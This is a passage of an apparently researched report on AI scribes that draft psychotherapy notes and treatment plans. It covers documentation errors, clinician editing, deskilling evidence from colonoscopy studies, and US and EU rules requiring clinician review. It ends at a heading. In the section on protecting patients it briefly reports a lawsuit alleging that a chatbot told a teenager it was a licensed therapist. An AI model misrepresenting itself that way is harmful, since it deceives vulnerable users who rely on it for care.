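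Suppose Ms. R. arrives in week six after sleeping three hours a night and clearing her backlog at work. A model given her treatment plan for major depression could write "reports improved energy and productivity, progressing toward goals". She did report more energy, and the note would look fine to an auditor, but it would present the best evidence against the diagnosis as a sign that the treatment was working.

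Clinicians catch some of these errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues found that clinicians deleted symptoms that seemed to come from earlier context and had no support in the current visit. The study could not show how many such symptoms clinicians missed.

Even a low error rate adds up over a course of therapy. Suppose each session has a 4% chance of adding a false statement that the reviewer misses. The chance that a 20-session record contains at least one is:

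1 − (1 − 0.04)^20 = 1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 0.56

So about 56% of such records would contain a false statement. The figure would be 18% with a 1% chance per session and 88% with a 10% chance. The 4% is illustrative, since nobody has measured this rate in therapy.

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that nobody corrects an error later. Real errors probably cluster, for example when a scribe makes more mistakes with one patient's accent. At the same average error rate, clustering would mean that fewer records contain errors, but some of those contain several.

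If each false statement stayed in its own note, an average of 0.8 of the 20 notes would contain one (20 × 0.04). If every later draft repeated it, the average would be:

20 − (0.96 + 0.96^2 + ... + 0.96^20) ≈ 6.6

Repetition would thus put false statements in about eight times as many notes, but it would also give the therapist more chances to notice them. If she had a one-in-five chance of catching a repeated error in each note, it would last about five notes on average in a long course of treatment. However, she may find it harder to question a statement she has already signed several times.

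### Notes that satisfy insurers

A progress note that describes a conversation without naming an intervention can cost a clinic money, and AI can easily supply a name. Suppose Ms. R. spends a session talking about her father while her therapist mostly listens. Because the plan calls for cognitive behavioral therapy, the draft might describe the session as "cognitive restructuring", a technique for examining and changing unhelpful thoughts. If the therapist signs it, the record will show a treatment Ms. R. didn't receive.

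Some evidence suggests that drafts lean this way. In Shah and colleagues' comparison, the plan section averaged 29 words in the therapists' notes and 78.5 in the models'. Therapists tended to write one sentence about the next session, while the models added short-term and long-term goals. At Talkspace, clinicians validated Smart Notes with a rubric that required a documented diagnosis, defined treatment goals and three other elements. These requirements are reasonable, but a note can meet all of them and still misdescribe the session.

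None of this shows that insurers' demands caused the extra content, since goals are part of good care as well as billing. Clinicians also wrote for auditors long before AI. To isolate the effect of billing, researchers could draft notes from the same sessions with and without an insurer's template and compare the number of goals and interventions that the recordings don't support.

### How much clinicians edit

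Talkspace's therapists submitted more than 286,000 AI-drafted notes in about a year, and on average the submitted note was 93% similar to the draft. McCrudden and colleagues, who work for the company, used a measure called the Dice-Sørensen coefficient:

similarity = 2 × (text the two versions share) ÷ (length of draft + length of final note)

If the company calculated similarity by words, a 200-word draft would score 93% after a therapist replaced 14 words. Those 14 words could correct a diagnosis or just improve the style.

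The app requires at least one edit to prevent passive acceptance, but changing a single word would apparently be enough. Before the launch, the developers adjusted the model's instructions until the average similarity between drafts and final notes stayed above 90%. They treated similarity as a sign of quality, which is reasonable if therapists correct errors, but similarity will also be high if therapists overlook them. The researchers could not tell which was happening because they did not compare the notes with session transcripts. About 98% of the therapists' ratings were positive, but therapists rated only 6.5% of the notes.

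Guo and colleagues examined 713 edits that clinicians made to 200 notes from a California health system. Orders for tests and procedures were involved in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnosis in 26%. Only 7% changed the language style, so these clinicians were clearly doing more than polishing. But the sample included only notes that someone had edited, and just two of the 200 came from psychiatry.

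Longer notes can also contain less of the clinician's own writing. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of dermatologists whose notes grew by 30 to 50 words with a scribe, while the part they contributed fell by nearly half. But *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which notes became shorter, perhaps because they were more efficient or because they left things out.

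### What happens when doctors edit drafted replies

Experiments in other branches of medicine show more clearly how an AI draft changes what clinicians write, because they compare replies to patients that the same doctors wrote with and without one. For *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six cancer specialists to answer invented patient messages on their own, then to edit GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send.

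The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited replies averaged 160. The kinds of information in the edited replies differed clearly from those in the doctors' own replies, but not significantly from those in the drafts. The doctors also agreed with each other much more after editing, with kappa rising from 0.10 to 0.52.

The drafts explained more than the doctors' own replies and gave more self-care advice, which was an improvement, but they were less likely to tell a patient to come in for an examination. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if left unedited, mostly because the drafts got the urgency of the problem wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

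Most physicians in the patient-message experiment described earlier did not adequately correct the errors in their drafts. Some may have edited a draft but left the error in, so the number who sent flawed drafts unchanged could be smaller.

In ordinary practice, doctors reject many AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used a draft for 58% of messages, and that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. These doctors seem to have discarded the drafts they disliked and changed little in the others. A therapist has less freedom to discard a drafted progress note, because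 she then has to write a whole note herself, while she can answer a message in two lines.

### What notes written from memory leave out

Human notes are a flawed standard of comparison. The therapists' notes in Shah and colleagues' study covered less than a third of what a good note should contain, and 13% of their sentences had errors. In one of the Berlin interviews, the doctor wrote that the patient had remembered all three words in a memory test. The recording showed that she hadn't, and the AI report was right. Fox and colleagues cite a software company's study that found invented content in 31% of the company's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

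Memory may also favor whatever the clinician already believes. If Ms. R.'s therapist leaves the session thinking about depression, the therapist may forget the good periods Ms. R. mentioned by the time she writes her note. A recording would still contain them. It can correct both the therapist's memory and the AI's summary if the clinic keeps it and someone has a reason to check it.

A scribe can also help during the session. The psychiatrists in Dubai said that the software labeled skipped parts of the assessment "not done", and one had time to ask about past trauma. An actor playing a patient with OCD noticed that psychiatrists spotted her picking at her dress sooner when they weren't typing. These are impressions from a small simulation, but a therapist who uses a scribe could plausibly learn more about her patient and still sign a less accurate note.

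### Is writing the note part of thinking about the patient?

A therapist who writes her own note has to decide what mattered in the session and how it fits together. While describing Ms. R.'s work, she might remember the good patches and realize she never asked about them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that psychologists who only edit AI notes may reflect less and remember their cases less well.

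Its evidence comes from other kinds of work. In one experiment, people wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no help. The chatbot group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and their writing got worse when they lost access to the chatbot. But writing an essay is different from writing a progress note, and lower brain activity during an easier task isn't necessarily harmful.

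The cancer specialists' replies are closer to clinical work. When the doctors wrote alone, they made different choices about what to tell the same patient, and many of those differences disappeared when they edited the same draft. This suggests that they had been making some of their decisions as they wrote. They may also have been too busy to write more than 34 words and welcomed a fuller answer.

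Some note-writing involves little thought. The therapists who wrote one-sentence plans in Shah and colleagues' study probably weren't working out a case formulation, and a therapist finishing her notes at nine in the evening may be thinking mainly about the insurer. Some of the thinking could also move into the session, as the psychiatrists in Dubai described.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning therapists to write their own session notes or edit AI drafts. A week later, they could ask each therapist to explain the case without looking at the record, and check how much she remembers that isn't in the note.

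## Do clinicians lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI does the drafting?

If Ms. R.'s therapist edits AI notes instead of writing her own, she may remember less about Ms. R. a week later. After two years of editing drafts, she might also find it harder to work out a new case by herself, and a colleague who trained with the software might never have learned how. No study appears to have followed therapists or psychiatrists to find out. The best clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where one study found a worrying drop in unaided performance and two others did not.

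### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning the wrong thing

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates deskilling and never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into her own later reasoning. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What happens | What a study has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A clinician loses an ability she had | Her unaided performance falls by more than that of similar clinicians who don't use AI |
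| Never-skilling | A trainee doesn't acquire an ability because AI did the work | Trainees who use AI improve less at unaided work than similar trainees who don't |
| Mis-skilling | A clinician learns the AI's errors | Working alone, she makes those errors more often than similar clinicians who never used the AI |

In every case, researchers have to test people with the AI switched off. Greengrass points out that good performance with help says little about what someone has learned. Researchers also need a test from before the AI arrived and a comparison group, because performance changes for many other reasons:

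effect of AI = (change in unaided score among AI users) − (change among similar clinicians without AI)

Suppose trainees who use AI drafts go from 50 to 60 points on a test of case formulation over a year, while trainees who write everything themselves go from 50 to 70. The effect of the AI is 10 − 20 = −10 points. Without the second group, a researcher would see only that the trainees who used AI had improved.

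A little evidence of mis-skilling comes from outside mental health. Experiments suggest that people who have worked with a biased AI system may keep making its mistakes when they do the task alone. The physicians described earlier came to believe that a meaningless AI label predicted how well a drug would work, and a false belief like that could persist after they stopped using the software.

### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

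In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four clinics in Poland. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change so the doctors could get used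 to it.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study measured doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using AI, which no earlier study of colonoscopy had done. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so it gives only the first half of the formula above. If detection in similar clinics without AI had fallen by 4 points over the same winter, AI would have accounted for only 2 points of the decline.

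Something else may have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

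Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI software raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. In their own study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower the rate with or without the software. So would careless searching, because the software can only mark a growth the doctor has brought into view. The software may also have helped less than it did in the trials, as some studies of routine practice have found.

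Osmani also doubted that anyone with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed a habit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark something might keep waiting when it is off, even though she could still search as well as ever if she tried. Patients would be no better off, but doctors would need to be reminded to search, not retrained.

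Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favorably in a letter that shares the study's title. They suggest that once a tool does a task reliably, clinicians practice it less and focus on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if clinics fail to preserve the abilities needed when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish data offer little support for such a benefit. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they don't seem to have made up for missing minor growths by finding more major ones. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

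### Two studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, rather than counting adenomas.

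| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on but made no significant difference to the others. Neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly by the end, after adjustment for differences between patients.

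This is less reassuring than it may seem. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen by 5 points, nearly as much as the Polish doctors' rate did. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the first that a less attentive doctor misses.

The result for the less experienced doctors is even harder to interpret. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might be expected to improve with practice in that time. If they would have improved without AI, the finding of no change is consistent with never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after the first 300 examinations. If the same was true of these doctors, AI had little improvement to prevent. A comparison group of trainees without AI would have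 shown how much improvement to expect. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

The Norwegian and Polish studies also addressed different questions. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A therapist whose AI scribe fails one afternoon is in the same position as the Polish doctors, working unaided for a short time but otherwise still using AI.

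The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), comes from a single center in Japan that installed AI in half its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to do well, and the others showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for a loss of skill to appear, but also for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide that loss. The study excluded novices, so it provides no evidence about never-skilling.

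Together, the three studies suggest that using AI is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of colonoscopy skill among experienced doctors. It could still cause a smaller loss, or one that lasts only as long as the doctor keeps using AI.

Finding polyps is also very different from planning therapy. It depends on steady visual attention for about ten minutes, which can slip and recover quickly, while case formulation depends on knowledge and reasoning that a therapist builds over years. Skill in case formulation might therefore fade more slowly, but also take longer to return.

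### What psychologists and psychiatrists fear

The warnings from within mental health rest on reasoning rather than any measured loss of skill in therapists. The psychologist John Gavazzi makes the fullest argument in *The Illusion of Competence* (2026). He holds that clinicians become experts by forming a view of a case, finding out that it is wrong and revising it, and that software that supplies the view takes away this practice. Because the notes and plans still look competent, he argues, neither the clinician nor anyone reading the record has reason to notice.

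Gavazzi illustrates this with an invented psychologist, Dr. Mendez, who at first asks a language model for occasional suggestions. Because this is convenient, Dr. Mendez gradually starts consulting it earlier, though no single step looks like a decision to stop thinking. Eventually the psychologist gets the model's answer first and only thinks about how to revise it.

The argument's first premise, that ordinary practice builds skill, may be its weakest. Experience adds very little to the accuracy of clinicians' judgments, so practice may build less skill than Gavazzi assumes, and losing some of it may do less harm. He could reply that studies of accuracy miss much of what therapists do, such as noticing, in his examples, a pause before an answer, a slight lean forward, or a catch in the voice when a client mentions his father. But a therapist who uses a scribe still sits with her patients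 and gets just as much practice at noticing these things. AI drafting would weaken that ability only if writing the note helps her learn what to look for. Gavazzi believes it does, and he may be right, but nobody has tested it.

*Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026), a short feature article in the British Journal of Psychiatry, lists treatment plans among the tasks that physicians now hand to AI. Monteith and colleagues worry most about younger and less experienced physicians, who may come to rely on AI too much.

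*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* goes further and warns of a generation of psychologists who cannot work without the technology. It is a commentary, and it acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from other fields. It also treats the Polish study as clear proof of deskilling, which is more than Budzyń and colleagues claim. Another of its sources, a study of 666 people from the general population, found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. That could mean AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike thinking critically use more AI.

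The case for never-skilling is stronger in principle, because a trainee has no earlier ability to fall back on. According to *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), trainees learn by taking on progressively harder cases under supervision, and AI that always provides the solution cuts this process short. Greengrass adds that the risk may be greatest in ambiguous cases, since these teach the most and are also where people most want help. A trainee who had always received finished drafts might hear about Ms. R.'s good patches and not know that they mattered.

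### When AI helps people learn

AI could also make better clinicians, because software could give therapists far more feedback than a supervisor has time for.

The case formulations of the five novice counselors described earlier improved in some respects after revision with GPT-4o, and supervisors made fewer comments about unrealistic goals. But Dai and colleagues measured the quality of the documents, not what the counselors had learned. They didn't ask the counselors to formulate another case without AI, and they had no comparison group that revised its first draft unaided, though second drafts are often better than first ones. They call for longer studies to check whether any improvement lasts, and in the meantime advise novices to write their own draft before consulting AI.

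The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors show why it matters to test clinicians again after the AI is turned off. Their detection rate rose by almost 8 points while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to persist, but found no lasting improvement once it was off.

Software that makes the trainee do the work may be more useful. A language model can play the part of a patient, so a trainee can practice difficult conversations repeatedly without risk to anyone. In a randomized trial, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counselors practice with a simulated patient, and gave some of them AI feedback on their replies. Those who got feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who only practiced did not improve, and they got worse at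 expressing empathy. Feedback therefore seems to matter more than practice alone. The trial doesn't show whether the gains last for months or carry over to real clients.

AI feedback can teach bad habits too. If a model tends to recommend cognitive behavioral therapy for every case, a trainee who learns from its comments may do the same.

### Which skills are still worth having?

Losing skill at some part of treatment planning would matter little if AI were always available and reliably better at it. Few people worry that accountants have become worse at long division. Similarly, a therapist probably doesn't need to phrase a measurable goal in the style an insurer prefers or remember every heading in the template.

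Allan Tucker, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, imagines someone responding to the colonoscopy study with "who cares if more cancer is identified". He answers that an unsupervised system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. The question is fair, but the Polish clinics did not detect more adenomas with AI than they had before its introduction. In treatment planning, nobody has yet shown that AI drafts lead to better results for patients, so it is too early to assume that clinicians can do without the skills the drafts replace.

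Clinicians need some skills because AI does the drafting. A therapist can't judge whether a drafted formulation fits her patient unless she could have written a reasonable one herself. If she has lost that ability, she can correct the draft's grammar but not its account of the case.

Others are necessary because clinicians need them when AI is absent. Suppose a therapist asks a patient about suicide, and he looks away and takes a few seconds before saying he is fine. She has to notice this and decide, before he leaves, whether to ask again, call his wife or arrange an emergency assessment. A draft that arrives after the session comes too late, and a transcript would record only that he said he was fine. Similarly, the best time to ask Ms. R. about her good patches was in the session, while she was still talking about them.

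Therapists also have to work without AI for reasons more common than computer failure. Patients can refuse to be recorded, and those who refuse may include people with paranoia or an abusive partner, whose cases are often among the hardest. A therapist who plans well only from an AI draft would give worse care to patients who refuse. Therapists also work without AI when they take crisis calls, visit patients at home or explain their reasoning in court.

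### A study that would settle the question

A group of clinics about to introduce AI drafting could answer much of this question by randomly assigning half of its therapists to start immediately and the rest about a year later. Researchers would recruit experienced therapists and trainees separately, because experienced therapists might lose skill while trainees might fail to gain it.

At the start and after six and twelve months, each therapist would interview an actor playing a patient, then write a formulation and treatment plan without AI. The study would use actors because a written case, though easier to arrange, would give the therapist the evidence she is supposed to gather. The actor would mention one crucial fact only in passing, much as Ms. R. did. The researchers would record whether the therapist asked about it, whether it appeared in her formulation and whether it changed the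 plan. Specialists who didn't know which group she was in would score the result. The order of the cases would vary so that an easier case at twelve months wouldn't be mistaken for improvement.

If AI causes deskilling, experienced therapists who use it would show a larger drop in unaided scores than those who don't, and if it causes never-skilling, trainees who use it would improve less than other trainees. To detect mis-skilling, the researchers could run the clinics' software on recordings of the same interviews and list its mistakes. If therapists who had used the software made the same mistakes more often than other therapists when working alone, they had probably learned them from it.

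After the twelve-month test, the first group would work without AI for a month and take another test before the second group started using AI. If the gap remained, that would suggest a real loss of skill rather than a change of habit that a month without AI could reverse. Each therapist should also complete a case with AI, because a clinic might reasonably accept slightly worse unaided plans if the plans its therapists actually use became much better.

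Such a study would have to be much larger than any described here. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The study would need about 180 therapists in each group, and the same number of trainees, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a loss of only 0.12 standard deviations, about the size of the advantage from experience, would require more than 1,100 per group. A loss that small could easily go undetected, though it would also do less harm.

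## What do laws and professional guidance require of the reviewing clinician?

A therapist is responsible for each treatment plan as soon as she signs it. At least two American states, Illinois and Colorado, now require mental health clinicians to review and approve AI-drafted plans. California's legislature passed a similar bill in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it a month later. All three measures rely on the phrase "review and approval", so how well they protect patients depends on what that phrase means.

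### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. Under the Act, licensed professionals may not let AI produce therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". They also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. After a hearing, the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

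The act's rules are looser for notes than for plans. AI may prepare therapy notes as long as the professional keeps "full responsibility" for the output, but the act doesn't expressly require her to review them. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the patient must consent in writing, knowing that AI will be used and why. A scribe that writes the note and the plan together therefore produces text under two different standards. The summary that left out Ms. R.'s good patches falls under the looser one.

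Another clause of the Illinois law forbids clinicians to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and makes no exception for output that a clinician has reviewed. This may go further than legislators intended, because psychiatric notes routinely describe a patient's mood. An AI scribe that writes "mood depressed" because the patient said she felt low has arguably only summarized her words. If it infers her mood from her tone of voice, the clinician who uses it may be breaking the law.

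The act covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. If Ms. R.'s clinic were in Illinois, the act's review requirement would apply to the therapist who signed the referral for an antidepressant. It would also apply to a psychiatric nurse who received the referral, but not to a psychiatrist, who would still have duties under the laws that govern medical practice.

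Colorado's law has been in force since August 12, 2026. According to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the law has the same requirement for treatment plans and a stricter one for notes, because clinicians are responsible for reviewing any AI output they use for support tasks. Licensing boards can discipline those who break the rules. The law does not make clinicians liable for defects or failures attributable to the software's developer or deployer (the organization that puts it into use).

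That division of responsibility would be hard to apply to Ms. R.'s draft. Leaving out her good patches could count as a software failure, and signing the draft anyway as a failure of review. A licensing board or court would have to decide how to divide the blame.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's SB 903 was more detailed. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, required review and approval of diagnoses and assessment results as well as treatment plans. It included psychiatrists and counted supervised trainees and social work interns as licensed professionals. A trainee could apparently have approved an AI-drafted plan, despite having the least experience to help her recognize errors.

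| | Illinois | Colorado | California SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted plan | Clinician reviews and approves it | Clinician reviews and approves it | Clinician reviews and approves it, along with any diagnosis |
| AI-drafted note | Clinician keeps full responsibility | Clinician is responsible for reviewing it | Clinician keeps responsibility for clinical decisions |
| Faulty software | No exemption for the clinician | No liability for faults attributable to the developer or deployer | No discipline under the bill for faults outside her control in a tool her employer required |
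| Enforcement | Fines up to $10,000 per violation | Discipline by licensing boards | Action by licensing boards |

The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, summarizes his message. Newsom considered the restrictions too broad and objected to requiring professionals to directly approve routine screening determinations. He invited further work on ways to preserve professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

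The state's hospital and medical associations had made a similar complaint in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). They argued that the bill would restrict AI tools that help direct patients to the right care, and that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI. The final text allowed software to give a patient a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, score it and send the score to a clinician, but not to use the score to judge how urgently the patient needed care unless a professional reviewed and approved that judgment.

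Much of the dispute was therefore about screening, and Newsom's reported reasons do not specifically mention treatment plans. He also signed a related bill, AB 1979, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment when decision-support software informs care. That duty falls on the institution, while Illinois's review requirement falls on the individual professional.

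### Would a one-click signature comply?

Suppose Ms. R.'s therapist works in Illinois, opens a 600-word draft plan and clicks "sign" four seconds later. She has clearly approved the plan. The act doesn't define "review", so a regulator would probably start with the word's ordinary meaning. Nobody can review 600 words in four seconds, so if the regulator knew the timing, the therapist would have a weak defense.

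But the regulator might never find out, because the record could look the same whether she read the plan carefully or never read it. The act does not require the clinic to log when she opened the draft or to keep the AI's version for comparison.

Suppose she spends two and a half minutes reading every line, changes "insomnia" to "poor sleep", and signs. She has very likely complied, even though the plan still treats Ms. R. for the wrong condition. She would probably also have complied if she had signed the draft on Friday, after seeing 20 other patients since the Monday session.

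The clinician could also comply without looking at the transcript. Illinois law does not require that she have access to it, and the clinic may already have deleted it. She also does not have to form her own view of the case before opening the draft. SB 903 would have left the same gaps, since its long list of definitions did not include one for a review.

Legislators may have had good reasons to leave the term undefined. A clinician could easily meet a minimum reading time by leaving the draft open without reading it, and a rule that suits a treatment plan could be excessive for a note about a rescheduled appointment. Licensing boards also have experience applying broad standards to professional conduct. But a therapist cannot tell in advance how much checking is enough, and a clinic that wants fast signatures has little reason to ask for more than the minimum.

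### Protecting patients and blaming the signer

Supporters of these laws point first to software that operates without a clinician. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a lawsuit over a chatbot that allegedly told a teenager it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The teenager died by suicide in 2024. The associations of psychologists and family therapists that co-sponsored SB 903 listed products that companies advertise as "AI therapists". They argued that AI lacks the training, judgment and accountability of a licensed clinician, whom a state board can investigate and discipline.

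Requiring a licensed professional makes a major difference for a patient who would otherwise have only a chatbot, because it involves someone trained to recognize danger and gives the patient somewhere to complain. Ms. R. already has a therapist, who was going to sign the plan anyway, so for her a requirement for "review and approval" mostly confirms who is responsible if the plan is wrong.

Critics of such rules can fairly object that the therapist is the wrong person to hold solely responsible. She may not have chosen the software, designed its template or decided how many patients she sees in a day. Her clinic can use the time saved to book more appointments, but she is still responsible for the errors. Of the three measures, the Illinois law protects her least, because it holds her fully responsible for the output and has no exemption for faulty software. The state can also fine companies,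 but the therapist must review the plan.

SB 903 was meant to divide responsibility more fairly between clinicians and employers. Under the June version, a clinician who chose an AI tool herself was responsible for deploying it lawfully, but if her employer required or authorized the tool, the employer was responsible. The clinician still had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. The final version made clinicians responsible for their own use in every case, but protected them from discipline under the bill if a violation resulted "solely" from an element they couldn't control in a required tool.

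That protection was narrow. It might have covered a template with no heading for past periods of high mood, but probably not a schedule that left two minutes to review each plan, because a clinician's workload is not part of the software. It also applied only to enforcement under the bill, not to malpractice suits.

Clinicians' representatives seem to have considered the arrangement acceptable, since the bill's sponsors included a health workers' union as well as the professional associations. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counselors, clinical social workers and family therapists, lists its position as "support if amended" in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). There is also a good argument for keeping the signer partly responsible. Ms. R.'s therapist is the only professional who heard the whole session, and she would have less reason to read the plan if nothing could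 happen to her for signing a bad one.

A clinician can be responsible for a decision without being free to make it. On the same day as SB 903, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision-support software. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards outside that office's expertise. Bihorac points out that the law still doesn't settle what happens when a clinician's judgment requires her to resist a system her institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

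### When a patient sues

Malpractice law is separate from fines and discipline. In general, a patient who sues must show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused harm. Under that test, following AI advice does not excuse poor care, and rejecting it is not negligent in itself. Courts have decided few cases about clinicians' use of AI, so much of what researchers know about likely verdicts comes from experiments.

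In 2021 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia and two colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted it more favorably than one who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no comparable advantage. The scenarios involved drug doses, not therapy, and participants did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, the results suggest that a clinician who rejects an AI's recommendation of standard care may take a legal risk even if her judgment is sound.

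The draft for Ms. R. recommends conventional treatment for major depression. If an antidepressant triggered mania, her therapist could argue that the treatment followed standard practice. Ms. R.'s lawyer could reply that a careful therapist would have asked about the good patches, and use the session transcript to show that Ms. R. had mentioned them. A clinic worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer to delete transcripts, although they are the best evidence for checking a draft.

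The software company or the clinic might also argue in its defense that the therapist should have overridden the AI. AB 2575 would have limited this kind of defense. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom's veto message did not discuss that provision, so his view of it is unknown.

### Rules for the software itself

US federal law approaches review from the software's side. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

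- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four conditions does not need the clearance or approval that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many medical devices. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

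The fourth condition is more specific than the state laws, because a recommendation with no reasons would fail it. But it requires only that a clinician be able to check the software's reasoning, so software can avoid FDA review even if the clinician never does. Experiments show that professionals often accept bad advice.

It would also offer Ms. R. limited protection, since her draft could give an accurate basis for every recommendation and still omit the good patches. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that software alert users to missing or unexpected data. But a program that drafts the plan from a summary cannot report a remark that the summary left out.

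Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that gave its therapists no time to review drafts would have trouble showing that it met the support requirement.

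Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment would probably count as high-risk if EU medical device law required an outside body to assess it, while a simple transcription tool probably would not. Article 14's duties don't apply to AI in medical devices yet. The act originally set a start date of August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2, 2028.

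### What professional guidance adds

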